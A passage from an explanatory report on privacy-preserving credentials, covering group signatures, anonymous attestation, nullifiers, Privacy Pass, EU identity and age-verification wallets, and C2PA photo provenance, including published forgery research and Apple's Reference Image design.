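The manager calculates T₃ − k₁T₁ − k₂T₂, which subtracts aH and bH to leave A, and then looks up A in a membership list to find the name. For example, with numbers modulo 101 in place of points, let A = 5, H = 30, k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 3, so that U = 15 and V = 10. A member who picks a = 4 and b = 7 sends 60, 70 and 32. The manager calculates 32 − 120 − 210 = −298, which is 5 modulo 101. The member can't avoid identification by encrypting a meaningless value, because the zero-knowledge proof covers the encrypted A as well.

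The signature contains three curve points and six numbers, regardless of the group's size. In Boneh and colleagues' scheme it took 192 bytes, for security comparable to 1,024-bit RSA. On the larger curve that BBS credentials use, the same nine values would take 336 bytes.

Short signatures require trust in an issuer and a manager, which can be separate organisations. The issuer generates the members' private keys and so could sign as any of them, although Boneh and colleagues sketch a variant that prevents this. The manager can identify the signer of every signature, including members whom nobody suspects. Rivest and colleagues reject group signatures for the cabinet leak because the prime minister may control the manager. But someone who copies the key from a member's seized phone still can't recognise that member's old signatures without the manager's numbers.

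To find one suspect's signatures, a group manager would ordinarily have to open everyone's. Traceable signatures, proposed in 2004, let the manager release data that identifies one member's signatures and leaves the others closed. This limits the intrusion, but the manager still chooses the suspect. *Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version meant to withstand quantum computers.

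The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have standardised group signatures, but the move to quantum-resistant ones is unfinished. Delhom, Fouque and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Group Signatures, Revisited*, judged in the spring that no efficient quantum-resistant schemes existed, and proposed their own. *DGSP*, by Fadavi, Azimi and colleagues (2026), describes another, built only from hash functions and symmetric encryption. Signing takes under two milliseconds. The group's manager can identify who made a signature, and anyone can then check that the manager named the right member. The signatures are large, at 8,464 to 52,080 bytes in the software released with *DGSP*, depending on the settings. Members also have to keep fetching new certificates from the manager, who can see how many each member requests.

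### Direct anonymous attestation

A chip maker may want services to be able to check that they are talking to a genuine chip. If every chip showed its own certificate, services could use the certificate to track the chip's owner. With direct anonymous attestation, the chip instead proves that it belongs to the group of genuine chips, and no group manager can open a signature to identify the chip that made it. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, standardised the method for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers.

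The chip generates a secret key that never leaves it. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, checks that the chip is real and certifies the key without seeing it. For each attestation, the chip makes a Schnorr-type proof about its secret, and the computer around it extends this into a proof that the issuer certified the same secret. The issuer can't tell which chip the proof came from. A service has to trust the issuer to certify only real chips, but the owner's anonymity doesn't depend on trusting the issuer.

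The owner does have to trust the hardware. Researchers pointed out that commands in the TPM 2.0 standard leaked information about the secret key. On one common type of curve, the leak cut the protection from 128 bits to 85. It also meant that someone who later broke into the computer could recognise its past attestations. An earlier proposal to fix another flaw in the commands had the chip add a random number to each signature, but a dishonest chip could have used that number to secretly reveal its identity. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, proposes commands that avoid both the leak and this risk, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of the changes.

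*Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (Brickell and Li, 2010) describes EPID, a version that Intel put in its processors. A basic EPID signature has three points and five numbers, about 350 bytes on a 256-bit curve. Brickell and Li deliberately left out the opening power because a manager could use it to identify any chip's signatures at any time without the owner knowing.

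### Pseudonyms that expose double use

If the hospital can't tell its bidders apart, one developer could enter the same comparison ten times. The hospital can prevent this without learning the bidders' names by asking each one for a pseudonym that depends on the bidder's secret key and on the event, in this case the comparison. The standard formula, which Camenisch and colleagues give for the TPM, hashes the event's name to a number and raises that number to the power of the secret key. Cryptographers often call the result a nullifier, because a service accepts each one only once.

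Suppose the developer's key is again 7, the modulus is 23, and the hospital's comparison hashes to 3. The developer's nullifier is then 3⁷ mod 23, which is 2. If the developer enters a second time, it must present 2 again, and the hospital rejects the entry. If an insurer's comparison hashes to 4, the same key gives a nullifier of 8. With numbers of realistic size, nobody without the key can tell that the two nullifiers come from the same key. The developer also gives a zero-knowledge proof that it used the key in its credential. Otherwise, it could make up a new number each time.

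Nullifiers also work with ring signatures. *Obscura-PQ* (2026), a payment protocol for the Algorand blockchain, adds one to each signature so that nobody can spend a coin twice. It limits rings to ten members.

Whoever defines the event decides how much anonymity is left. If a service uses one event name for everything, all of a person's visits share a nullifier and the service can link them into a history. A signer's software should therefore refuse events that are too broad. Nullifiers also weaken anonymity when a key leaks. A plain either-or proof doesn't reveal which member signed even if every secret key leaks, but a nullifier depends on only one member's key. If the prison's management seized the source's phone and extracted its key, it could calculate the nullifier for the newsroom's upload page and compare it with the one on the published video.

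A nullifier can enforce a rate limit if it includes a counter. To allow each developer three submissions a month, the hospital has bidders include the month and a slot number (1, 2 or 3) in the nullifier's hash and prove in zero knowledge that the slot number is in that range. The three nullifiers look unrelated, so a developer that stays within the limit loses no anonymity, but a fourth submission has to repeat one of them.

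Some systems also reveal the cheat's identity. They force the signer to use the same Schnorr nonce for every message in a slot. One message reveals nothing, but with two, anyone can calculate the secret key, as when the prover in the first section reused a nonce. Forms of this technique date back to digital-cash designs of the late 1980s. Users don't have to trust a manager, because only a user's own second signature can reveal their identity. But a phone restored from an old backup might reuse a slot by accident and expose its honest owner.

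### Revoking a member nobody can identify

Attackers sometimes extract keys from chips, and the issuer must then be able to exclude the stolen key. This is simple if the key has become public. Each EPID signature includes a base and that base raised to the secret key. The base is normally random and new each time, so that signatures from the same key don't match. A verifier raises the base to each key on a published list of leaked keys and rejects the signature if any result matches. For example, if a signature contains the pair 3 and 2 and the leaked key is 7, the verifier rejects it because 3⁷ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by the modulus.

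This also exposes every earlier signature the chip made, including those from before the theft. Brickell and Li intended this as a penalty for the revoked chip, though the person penalised may be the victim of the theft. The issuer can't use the method to spy on a chip of its choice, because it doesn't know the chips' keys.

A thief may keep a stolen chip key private. In Brickell and Li's example, an attacker uses a stolen chip key to obtain a decryption key for films, then hides the decryption key in copying software. The manufacturer finds the software and works out which anonymous signature was used to obtain the decryption key. It can't tell which chip made that signature, so it puts the signature itself on a list. From then on, every chip must prove in zero knowledge that its key did not produce any signature on the list. If the pair 3 and 2 were on the list, a chip with the key 9 would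 prove that 3⁹ does not leave a remainder of 2, without revealing that the remainder is 18.

Honest chips stay anonymous, but each listed signature adds about 160 bytes to every new signature, so a list of a thousand would add 160 kilobytes. Brickell and Li accepted this increase because they expected revocation to be rare. A dishonest service could also use the list to recognize a returning visitor, by listing the visitor's last signature and waiting for someone who cannot produce the proof. Chips should therefore accept lists only from the revocation manager, and owners can at least check the list for their own signatures.

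Accumulators avoid the long proofs. An accumulator is one short value that represents a whole set, and each member keeps a small piece of data for proving, in zero knowledge, that they belong to the current set. Boneh and colleagues use the public point P₁ as the accumulator in their group signature. In the toy version modulo 101, let P₁ = 50 and x = 7. The member with e = 3 has A = 50/10 = 5, and a member with e = 13 has A = 50/20 = 53.

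To revoke the second member, the issuer publishes 13 and 53, and 53 becomes the new P₁. The remaining member updates their key to (53 − 5)/(3 − 13), which is 76 modulo 101. The new key is valid because 76 × 10 = 760, which is 53 modulo 101. The revoked member can't do the same, because they would have to divide by 13 − 13, which is zero. Signatures don't get longer, and still only the manager can identify who made the revoked member's old signatures.

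The drawback is that the remaining members have to update after every revocation. A member who has been offline for a month and signs with an old version of P₁ reveals that they are among the few who haven't updated, which may be enough to identify them. DGSP avoids these system-wide updates by listing the revoked member's certificates for verifiers to check.

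## Where private credentials are in use, and how well they have worked

EPID has reached more devices than any other scheme covered so far. Intel began building it into chips in 2008 and had issued more than two billion keys by 2016, but has since closed the service that checked EPID signatures. Other private credentials are still used for narrow purposes, such as letting people skip the puzzles that websites use to block bots. The largest test is in the European Union, whose member states must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026.

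### Chips with anonymity built in

Intel used EPID to protect films and later to support its secure hardware, an area of the chip that runs code in isolation. To check that an Intel processor was genuine, an online service forwarded the chip's signature to an Intel server for verification. Cloud companies became major customers for secure hardware. They wanted to run these checks inside their own data centres and had little need to hide which of their machines had signed. In 2018 Intel offered them an alternative based on ordinary ECDSA certificates, one per processor, and in April 2025 it shut the EPID service down.

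In 2018 researchers extracted EPID keys from Intel processors with an attack they called Foreshadow. Anonymity made this security failure worse. Verifiers couldn't link fully anonymous EPID signatures, so an attacker could use one stolen key to impersonate any number of genuine processors.

TPM chips are widespread, since Windows 11 requires one, but few services use their direct anonymous attestation feature. Most rely on a certifier that checks the chip's permanent certificate and then vouches for a new signing key. This is simpler, but it lets the certifier link that key to the certificate. WebAuthn, the web standard for logging in with security keys, offered anonymous attestation as an option in 2019 and dropped it in the 2021 version.

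### Early credentials for people

The cryptographer Stefan Brands developed U-Prove from work in the 1990s. It was the first of these schemes to attract a large software company. Microsoft bought the technology in 2008 and published the specification in 2010. An issuer couldn't recognise a U-Prove token when the holder showed it, but two showings of the same token could be linked, so holders needed a separate token for each showing they wanted to keep unlinked. Microsoft had connected U-Prove to CardSpace, a Windows feature for managing online identities, but cancelled the next version of CardSpace in 2011, which left U-Prove without a mainstream product.

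IBM's Idemix, built on Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's signatures, let people show one credential many times without those uses being linked to each other. An EU research project called ABC4Trust tested Idemix and Microsoft's U-Prove in two pilots. Pupils at a Swedish school used the credentials to log in to a private online community, and students at the University of Patras in Greece rated their courses anonymously after proving that they had attended enough lectures. The project ended in 2015, and neither pilot grew into a national service.

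Idemix lasted longest in the Netherlands. Researchers at Radboud University built IRMA ("I Reveal My Attributes") on it, first for smart cards and then as a phone app, now called Yivi. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* reports daily use across Dutch healthcare, government and education. Phone security chips can't do Idemix calculations, so Yivi splits each user's secret key between the phone and a server, which must take part whenever the user shows a credential. This protects against copying, but the server learns when the person uses the wallet.

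Yivi, formerly called IRMA, has had working unlinkable credentials for years but is still used mostly in the Netherlands. Bart Jacobs, who led the research, told Communications of the ACM that the Dutch government could have proposed Yivi as a model for a European wallet but did not. An identity system needs issuers and verifiers as well as an app, and governments control the most useful documents.

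### Privacy Pass

Tor is a network that hides people's internet addresses behind shared ones. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, saw abusive traffic coming from the same addresses as ordinary Tor users, so those users repeatedly had to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots. In 2017 Cloudflare and a group of academic cryptographers released Privacy Pass, a browser extension. Someone who solved one puzzle received a batch of tokens, each of which let them skip a later one.

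The server signs each token without seeing it. With the toy numbers used earlier (modulo 23, exponents modulo 11), if the server's secret key is 7, its public key is 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

1. The browser makes up a random token that hashes to 3. It picks a random mask, 4, and sends 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12.
2. The server raises 12 to its secret key and returns the result, 16.
3. The browser removes the mask by raising 16 to the power 3, because 4 × 3 = 12 leaves 1 modulo 11. The result is 2.

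The browser now holds the token, 3, and the number 2, which is the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 23. When the browser later presents both, the server repeats the calculation, gets 2 and accepts. It also records the token so that nobody can use it twice. The server can't connect this visit to the earlier one, when it received 12 and returned 16, because any token could have produced 12 under a suitable mask.

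A dishonest server could use a different key for each visitor and later recognize visitors by which key fits their credentials. To prevent this, the server attaches a Schnorr-type proof that it used the secret behind its published key [13]. Browsers also need a way to confirm that everyone else sees the same published key.

Apple brought private credentials to ordinary users in 2022 with Private Access Tokens, a feature of iOS 16. Apple checks that a request comes from a genuine device in good standing, without learning which website the person is visiting. A separate company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs the token without learning who the person is. A website that receives the token can skip the CAPTCHA. The IETF published the protocols as standards in June 2024.

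Privacy Pass probably spread because it is easy to adopt. The phone handles the tokens in the background, websites already pay companies like Cloudflare to filter traffic, and no government has to issue or certify anything. But a token shows only that someone vouched for its holder. An AI auditor could use tokens to confirm that a bidder had passed an audit, but it would need a separate signing key for each date to show when. Whoever vouches for token holders also gains power. If websites accepted only tokens backed by Apple, people with other devices would be shut out.

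### Google Wallet and World ID

In 2025 Google announced that its phone wallet would use the Longfellow software for age checks. On 3 July, Stapelberg (2025) announced in *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance* that Google had released the libraries as open source, and linked the release to a partnership with Sparkasse, the German savings banks, to support age checks in the EU.

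Others can now build on the code without depending on Google's wallet. ISRG, the non-profit that runs the free web certificate service Let's Encrypt, is working on the technology, and its partners at the SIROS Foundation plan to integrate that work into wwWallet, a European identity wallet. People who use Google's wallet still have to trust it because its software handles every request, even if the proof hides information from the website and the issuer.

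World ID, a credential that proves its holder is a unique human, had enrolled about 12 million people by spring 2025. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, launched it in 2023 and presents it as a way to tell people from AI bots. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and converts the images into a numerical code. The system compares this code with earlier ones to make sure nobody enrols twice. The person can then prove in zero knowledge that their key is on the list of enrolled keys. A separate nullifier for each application stops them from using the credential twice in the same application.

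World ID's problems have come mostly from enrolment rather than from its proofs. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, and in 2025 its High Court ordered the deletion of the biometric data. Spain's data protection agency ordered a temporary halt in March 2024 after complaints about the collection of children's data and the difficulty of withdrawing consent. Portugal and Hong Kong also intervened that year. Brazil's regulator banned payments for iris scans in January 2025 because it doubted that people who needed the money could consent freely.

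World has since begun splitting the iris codes into shares held by separate organisations. But preventing duplicates still requires something that stays the same when a person comes back, and an iris can't be replaced after a leak. AI developers are easier to enrol because company registration numbers are already public, so a scheme that allowed each developer one anonymous entry would not need biometrics.

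### Europe's identity wallet

The EU's revised identity law, which took effect in May 2024, requires more privacy than the technology planners chose for its digital identity wallets provides. A passage quoted by Lehmann says the wallet's technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else, after a credential is issued, obtain data that allows transactions to be "tracked, linked or correlated" unless the user explicitly authorises it. The Commission's reference framework, the technical plan for the wallets, relied on mdoc and SD-JWT credentials, which an issuer can trace with a verifier's help.

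In June 2024, a group of cryptographers including Camenisch, Lysyanskaya, Lehmann and shelat warned the Commission that this design didn't meet the law's requirements. They said one-use batches wouldn't fix the problem and recommended anonymous credentials, such as those based on BBS signatures. According to Caribou, a research organisation that reviewed the state of digital identity, version 1.6 of the framework left out zero-knowledge proofs because they were not on the list of approved electronic signature technologies.

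The list creates a circular problem, because governments need certified wallets, certifiers want approved methods with finished standards, and standards bodies move slowly when nobody has committed to deploying a method. The BBS specification was still a draft two years after the warning, and Bormann and Lehmann say current wallet proposals are based on classic signatures such as ECDSA.

The wallet may still be more private than what people use now. Böhmer, in *New publication on Privacy Aspects of the European Digital Identity Wallets*, finds its design substantially more protective than logging in to other services through Google, though with room for improvement. But the wallet will also hold government documents, so linking a person's transactions would do more harm. The EU institutions' data protection supervisor includes such linking among the wallet's risks (EDPS, 2025). In September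 2026, about three months before the deadline, digital rights groups were warning that the safeguards weren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, as Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported.

### The EU's age-verification app

Europe's separate age-check system has moved faster towards zero-knowledge proofs. The European Commission released its blueprint and began a pilot in July 2025, then added enrolment by passport and identity card in October. Governments and companies can adapt the blueprint's open-source app. An approved issuer checks someone's age once and gives their phone a batch of signed credentials that state only that the person is over 18.

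The first specifications for the EU age-verification tool made zero-knowledge proofs optional. EDRi's *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* points out that apps and websites "SHOULD" support them, whereas technical standards use "SHALL" for requirements. Yivi quotes the Commission's explanation that the extra complexity "could hinder the rapid adoption of the solution". According to an annex to the specification, the proofs were also optional because the chosen scheme relied on a "private, beta implementation" without peer review, and no suitable standard was expected "in the near term".

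When the app launched in April, The Next Web (2026) reported that it used zero-knowledge proofs, but Biometric Update found that month that they were ready to activate on Android and still pending on iPhones. Yivi inspected the code and found that only a demonstration version of the Android app could make such a proof, and that the official checking software couldn't read one. Yivi offers a competing wallet, but it based these findings on public code, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in August that the feature was still limited to the demonstration version.

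The European Commission changed the rule that same month. Its *EU Age Verification Blueprint* now lists zero-knowledge proof as the "mandatory" way to present a credential, with the plain mdoc as the fallback. France, Denmark, Greece, Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Ireland are piloting the system in 2026. In November, the Commission added links to testing instructions for the Danish and French versions.

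The fallback keeps age checks working when a phone or website can't handle the new proofs, but it lets a website and the issuer work together to identify a visitor. Websites also have little reason to install the new software if they can get the plain version by not supporting proofs. The European Commission's *Threat Model* rates the remaining risk of such collusion as low if the organisations running the system apply the required safeguards.

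Plain credentials also have a practical drawback. The specification recommends batches of 30 single-use credentials, valid for at most three months. Someone who proves their age more than once every three days would run out early and have to enrol again, which, according to Yivi, requires another passport scan. A zero-knowledge proof would let the phone reuse one credential safely.

How well the system can stop copying also depends on the phone. The threat model requires apps to use a phone's secure hardware where it exists, but it doesn't require every credential to be tied to such hardware, so an adult with an older phone might copy credentials to a child's. The Commission preferred this risk to excluding people with older phones, because the credential is only a yes-or-no statement and expires within months. That reasoning wouldn't apply to an AI safety certificate, where a copied credential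 could put an untested model into a hospital.

Yivi's most serious criticism concerns enrolment. The app read the passport and compared the user's face with the passport photo, all on the user's phone, then told the issuer the result. The issuer had no evidence that these checks had happened, so someone who controlled the phone could report a false age. The August revision requires issuers to verify that the app is genuine. Yivi had already argued that this would not be enough, because a genuine app doesn't prove that a genuine passport scan took place.

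Yivi's own system sends the passport's signed data to the issuer, which checks the government's signature. Data checked this way is much harder to fake, but the issuer sees the holder's name and document number, and the holder has to trust it to delete them. An AI auditor must likewise choose between accepting a developer's report of its own test results and running the tests itself, which would show it more of what the developer wants to hide.

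### The dispute over age checks

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* (EFF, 2026), Barnett opposes all mandatory age checks. Barnett's first objection is that the issuer could track each use of a credential. The issuer could do this with the plain fallback if websites report what they receive, but not with a proof that has issuer unlinkability.

The second objection is that, even without tracking, a government could pressure an issuer to stop serving someone, who would then lose access to every website that requires the credential. Cryptography can't stop an issuer from refusing, and credentials that expire every three months give the issuer regular chances to do so. EFF also cites an open letter in which more than 400 security researchers argued that age checks would do more harm than good even with privacy built in.

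Iain Corby, who heads the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), a trade body for companies that sell age checks, replied that the EFF was blaming the cryptography for problems caused by bad deployment. He argues that a system can have many issuers and keep each of them from learning where people use their credentials. Independent audits against international standards would show whether a system does this. ISO has published one standard for age checks and guidance on using zero-knowledge proofs for privacy.

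Corby is right about the mathematics, but the EU's experience supports the EFF on deployment. Its app launched with the main privacy feature switched off, even though the Commission had cryptographers' advice and open-source code. Audits would help if they tested the version people download, including its fallback.

An earlier EFF article, from 2025, pointed out that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't control who asks for someone's age, or how often, and doesn't stop a website from recording the visitor's internet address. People who now show an ID two or three times a week might have to prove their age to several websites a day. People who can't get an ID would be locked out. EDRi says the same of people without a suitable smartphone and people who refuse facial recognition. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, also warns of exclusion and of new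 points of control.

Law can limit who requests information. epicenter.works, an Austrian digital rights group, says the wallet law makes verifiers register the information they intend to request, though it complained that an early version of the framework failed to put this into practice. The age app has no such register. The Commission argues that a dishonest website would learn only that some visitor is over 18. That is a good answer to worries about excessive data collection, but it doesn't address the number of requests, which could grow because each one seems harmless.

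The case for these proofs depends on the alternative. Where a law already requires age checks, a proof is clearly safer than the passport scans or face images a website might otherwise collect. The EFF objects to the requirement itself, and a better proof makes such laws easier to pass. A similar argument could arise over AI, because if developers can prove compliance cheaply and privately, regulators may ask them to prove more things.

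### Who pays for privacy

Issuers usually earn money from identity checks by charging for each one, which a private system prevents. AVPA notes that issuers in the EU age system can't see individual transactions and typically have no contract with the websites, and therefore expects any fees to come from issuing credentials or certifying providers. The website that benefits from the check may pay the issuer nothing. States can cover the cost of a public wallet, but a private issuer may prefer a system that counts uses.

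Companies have adopted private credentials fastest where doing so benefited them. Cloudflare and Apple both wanted to spare their customers CAPTCHAs, and Google could offer age proofs without asking governments to change their signatures. Intel's cloud customers found anonymity inconvenient and of little benefit, so they moved to identifiable certificates.

An AI auditor would have less trouble getting paid, because the developer pays for the audit whether or not anyone later checks the credential. The hospital would still need a reason to install software that verifies anonymous proofs. It might find it easier to ask every bidder for an ordinary signed audit report that names the developer.

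## Provenance records for media that do not name the creator

Unlike the hospital, which can insist on a report that names the developer, a newsroom can't insist that its source inside a prison put their name on a video. C2PA, the leading standard for signed media, doesn't require a name, but it does require a certificate, and even a certificate without a name can link all the files from one phone. Google and Apple have each found a way to stop the public from linking the files, but both companies keep some ability to do it themselves.

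### What a C2PA manifest contains

Suppose the source photographs a beating with a camera app that supports C2PA. The app builds the manifest in four steps, following the example in C2PA's specification.

1. The app writes assertions, which are short statements about the photo. They typically describe the camera and the time, sometimes the location, and include a thumbnail. One assertion holds a hash of the image.
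2. It lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a record called the claim.
3. The phone signs the claim with a private key, and the app attaches a certificate for the matching public key. The certificate uses X.509, the format that secure websites also use.
4. The app embeds the assertions, the claim and the signature in the image file.

Altering a pixel breaks the match between the image and the hash in the assertion. Changing that hash to fit the altered image breaks the match between the assertion and the claim, and changing the claim invalidates the signature.

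The manifest also lists actions, such as creating or cropping the image. An action can include a field called digitalSourceType, which records whether the content came from a camera, a person using editing software or an AI system. Viewers see the value as a label. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a technical review for the World Privacy Forum, a research group, gives examples such as "Digital capture sampled from real life" and "Pure algorithmic media". A signature doesn't prove that the label is true, so the label is only as reliable as the signer.

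Viewers therefore need to know which signers to believe. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities that issue certificates to makers of cameras and software. Checking software rates a manifest as well-formed, valid or trusted, and gives the highest rating, trusted, only if the signature traces back to an authority on the list. In mid-2025 the World Privacy Forum reviewers found little public information about who managed the list or how C2PA tested applicants, although a formal conformance programme had opened that June.

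When someone edits the photo in a program that supports C2PA, the program adds a new manifest and keeps the old one in the file. Readers usually receive only the edited photo, so they can't check the original against the hash in the old manifest. The editing program does that check when it opens the original and records the result, which readers have to trust.

Early versions of the standard let a manifest name the people involved. Version 2.0 removed this in January 2024, and a month later a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), formed to handle identity. Its optional identity assertion lets a person use their own credential, such as one based on a government document, a professional membership or a social media account, to sign a list of hashes of other assertions in the manifest. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* treats the person's signature as evidence separate from the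 device's signature. A photographer who wants credit would add an identity assertion, and the prison source would leave it out.

### How a certificate without a name links files

Even without the identity assertion, a source's photos can still be linked to one another. If the phone uses the same certificate for every photo, the certificate's public key, serial number, validity dates and issuer's signature will match across them.

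A more private credential inside the identity assertion would not help much because, as Paquin points out, the device must still sign the claim with X.509, and that signature would link the files. C2PA adopted X.509 because it preferred established standards to new ones, and C2PA (2025) defends this choice as a way to fit into existing systems.

Stripping the manifest from the photo, as many websites do when people upload pictures, would destroy the newsroom's evidence and may not protect the source. C2PA supports what it calls durable credentials, where an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture lets software find a copy of the manifest in an online store. This feature is meant to preserve records that websites strip, but it could also bring back a record that the source deliberately removed. This can happen only if the app or a later program uploaded a copy.

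### Paquin's four remedies

Paquin compares four ways to protect a signer, and they suit different people. The table gives the results.

| Remedy | Can viewers link two files? | Can the issuer trace a file? | Does the current standard allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-signed certificate | Yes | There is no issuer | Yes |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No |
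| Zero-knowledge proof over an X.509 certificate | No | No | The first signature, yes; the anonymous version, no |

A self-signed certificate is made by the signer, without a certificate authority. Paquin's example is an unnamed artist like Banksy who wants the public to recognise that the same person made all the works. Viewers need to get the certificate from somewhere they trust, such as the artist's website. A self-signed certificate would be useless to the prison source, since anyone can make one for an AI-generated image.

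One-use certificates work like batches of one-use identity credentials and have the same weakness with respect to the issuer. They require an authority that can issue huge numbers of certificates, but today's verification software accepts them without changes.

BBS signatures let a holder prove facts from a credential without showing the signature. A news agency's photographer could use them to prove that they belong to the agency while hiding who they are from everyone, including the agency. Paquin suggests that an agency might want this because nobody could then force it to reveal the photographer's name. The C2PA standard would first have to adopt a version of X.509 that supports BBS or accept other types of credential. Paquin's prototype shows the basic mechanism with a toy credential from a demonstration issuer. The holder ties a proof to the hash of a C2PA file, and the verifier checks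 both the facts shown and the link to the file.

The fourth remedy works with the ordinary signature that phones already make, much as Longfellow does with identity documents. Software takes a signed photo and replaces the signature and certificate with a zero-knowledge proof of three facts:

- nobody has changed the file;
- the signer's certificate was valid when the software made the anonymous version;
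- the authority that issued the certificate is a trusted one.

The proof can name the authority or show only that the authority belongs to a trusted group. Naming an authority with few customers would leave the source in a small anonymity set.

Making the proof requires the signed file but not the phone's private key. A newsroom could therefore anonymise a photo it received from a source and publish it with a proof that readers could check. But the newsroom would have seen the source's certificate, so a source who doesn't trust the newsroom should run the software before sending anything.

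Paquin has a working prototype of this too, but existing checking programs can't read its output because it uses a signature algorithm and an assertion that are not in the standard. A reader who opened the photo in an ordinary viewer today would get no confirmation. Still, this is the most promising of the four for a source like ours. Camera makers wouldn't have to change their chips or certificates, so the people who write checking software would do most of the work.

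None of these remedies removes information from the assertions. If the manifest contains the camera's serial number or the prison's coordinates, the source also has to redact them.

### One-use certificates on the Pixel 10

Google uses single-use certificates for the Pixel 10, its 2025 phone. Google's servers supply signing keys only after hardware attestation shows that nobody has unlocked the phone's startup software or installed a modified operating system. A security chip in the phone then holds the keys. The Pixel Camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA's conformance programme currently offers.

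Google issues the certificates here, so the source's protection from Google depends on what the company recorded when it supplied each one. If it kept no link between certificates and phones, it has no such record to give a court. Viewers can't tell from the photo whether Google kept that link, and a company can change its record-keeping later.

### Forged camera signatures

In August 2026 the security researcher Buchanan showed that Android phones could sign images that no camera had taken. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) includes an AI-generated picture that a standard checking site accepted as an unedited photograph from the Pixel Camera app. YouTube also labelled one of Buchanan's videos "captured with a camera" when it was not.

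Buchanan never extracted a key from the security chip, but the chip could be made to sign images that weren't real photographs. It relies on the phone's operating system to pass it real ones, and someone who takes control of the operating system through a security flaw can pass it anything. Attestation detects phones whose owners have unlocked them in the ordinary way, but it generally can't detect an attack on a phone that was running approved software when it started, so Google's servers keep supplying it with keys.

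Google can fix software flaws through updates, but Buchanan argues that some phones also have hardware weaknesses that updates mostly can't remove, and concludes that C2PA on Android is broken beyond realistic repair. That may be too strong for everyday uses, since few people would go to this trouble to fake a picture of a damaged parcel. It is harder to dismiss for political or military images. Buchanan notes that governments, and the companies that sell them phone-hacking tools, collect unpublished flaws. These groups are among those with the most to gain from a convincing fake. The prison's management might also gain from one, if it wanted to discredit the newsroom by supplying a forged video and then exposing it.

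Buchanan notified the companies concerned at least 90 days before publishing. On the day the article appeared, the label disappeared from the YouTube video, and Buchanan presumed that Google had removed it by hand. Buchanan records no other response from Google. Removing one label does not affect other forgeries, and Buchanan posted another example.

In response to earlier forgeries, C2PA's defenders have argued that the standard was sound but particular products had implemented it badly. One of the standard's main drafters made this argument to the World Privacy Forum. It is less convincing here, because Buchanan attacked a product with C2PA's own top rating. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), a short paper by other researchers, had already advised against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

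Privacy makes it harder to repair the damage from a compromised phone. Once Google learned of the compromise, it would want to withdraw every photo the phone had signed. With one-use certificates, outsiders can't work out which photos those are, and Google can do so only if it kept the records that put the source at risk. With BBS or zero-knowledge proofs, even those records wouldn't be enough. Intel had a similar problem when attackers extracted EPID keys and nobody could link the resulting signatures. A camera maker therefore can't withdraw a compromised camera's old photos unless its system can identify which photos came from that camera.

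### Apple Reference Image

Six days after announcing the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple (2026) published the design of Reference Image, an optional mode on the main camera of that phone and the Pro Max. The mode signs pictures earlier in the capture process than other systems do. Apple argues that phones using other systems sign too late, after software has processed the picture, so an attacker who controls the operating system, or who feeds in false data behind the sensor, can change the picture before it is signed.

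But a raw sensor reading isn't a viewable picture. Each point on the sensor measures only one colour, and software has to fill in the other two and correct for the lens. Apple therefore splits the process into two stages, modelled on film, which it calls making a negative and developing it.

To make the negative, the phone restarts the sensor in a special mode that prevents the sensor's software from changing the pixel data. The sensor signs that data immediately after capture. A few details that can't alter the pixels, such as the zoom setting, come from outside the sensor, so the phone's security chip signs them. Controlling the operating system was enough for Buchanan's forgeries, but it would not let an attacker sign an invented picture here.

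#### Proving when the photo was taken

A phone's owner can set its clock to any date, so Apple uses signed timestamps from its own servers. Phones request a new one about every 15 minutes on average and keep the latest. The sensor signs the latest timestamp together with the pixels, and the phone requests another after the capture.

Suppose the phone received a timestamp at 14:00, the source took the photo at 14:09, and the second timestamp arrived at 14:10. The negative contains the first timestamp, which did not exist before 14:00, so the sensor can't have signed the negative earlier. The second timestamp shows that the negative existed by 14:10, so the source must have taken the photo between 14:00 and 14:10.

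The phone still works without a connection, but the proof then covers a longer period. If the source's phone had no signal inside the prison from 8:00 to 18:00, that period would be ten hours. This might suit the source better. A ten-minute window is more informative for readers, but it also lets the prison's management check the duty roster to see who was in the building, or in that corridor.

#### Developing the picture

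The negative stays on the phone until the owner decides to develop it. The phone then sends it to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers designed so that Apple can't see the data they handle. According to Gregory, who works for the human rights organisation WITNESS and was briefed by Apple, the servers check the sensor's signature and confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together. They then fill in the colours, adjust the tones, compress the image, and sign the result with an Apple signature that all reference images share and that is designed to stay secure for decades. Apple says experts can examine the software that does this (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Apple Reference Image*).

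The finished reference image accompanies the ordinary photo, which the owner can still edit. A viewer can compare the two to see what has changed. If the owner removes a bystander from the ordinary photo, that person still appears in the reference image, so publishing the reference image can expose them.

Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that Reference Image can show that several images came from the same iPhone. But a reader of his blog pointed out that Apple's design aims to prevent outside observers from telling whether any two reference images came from the same device.

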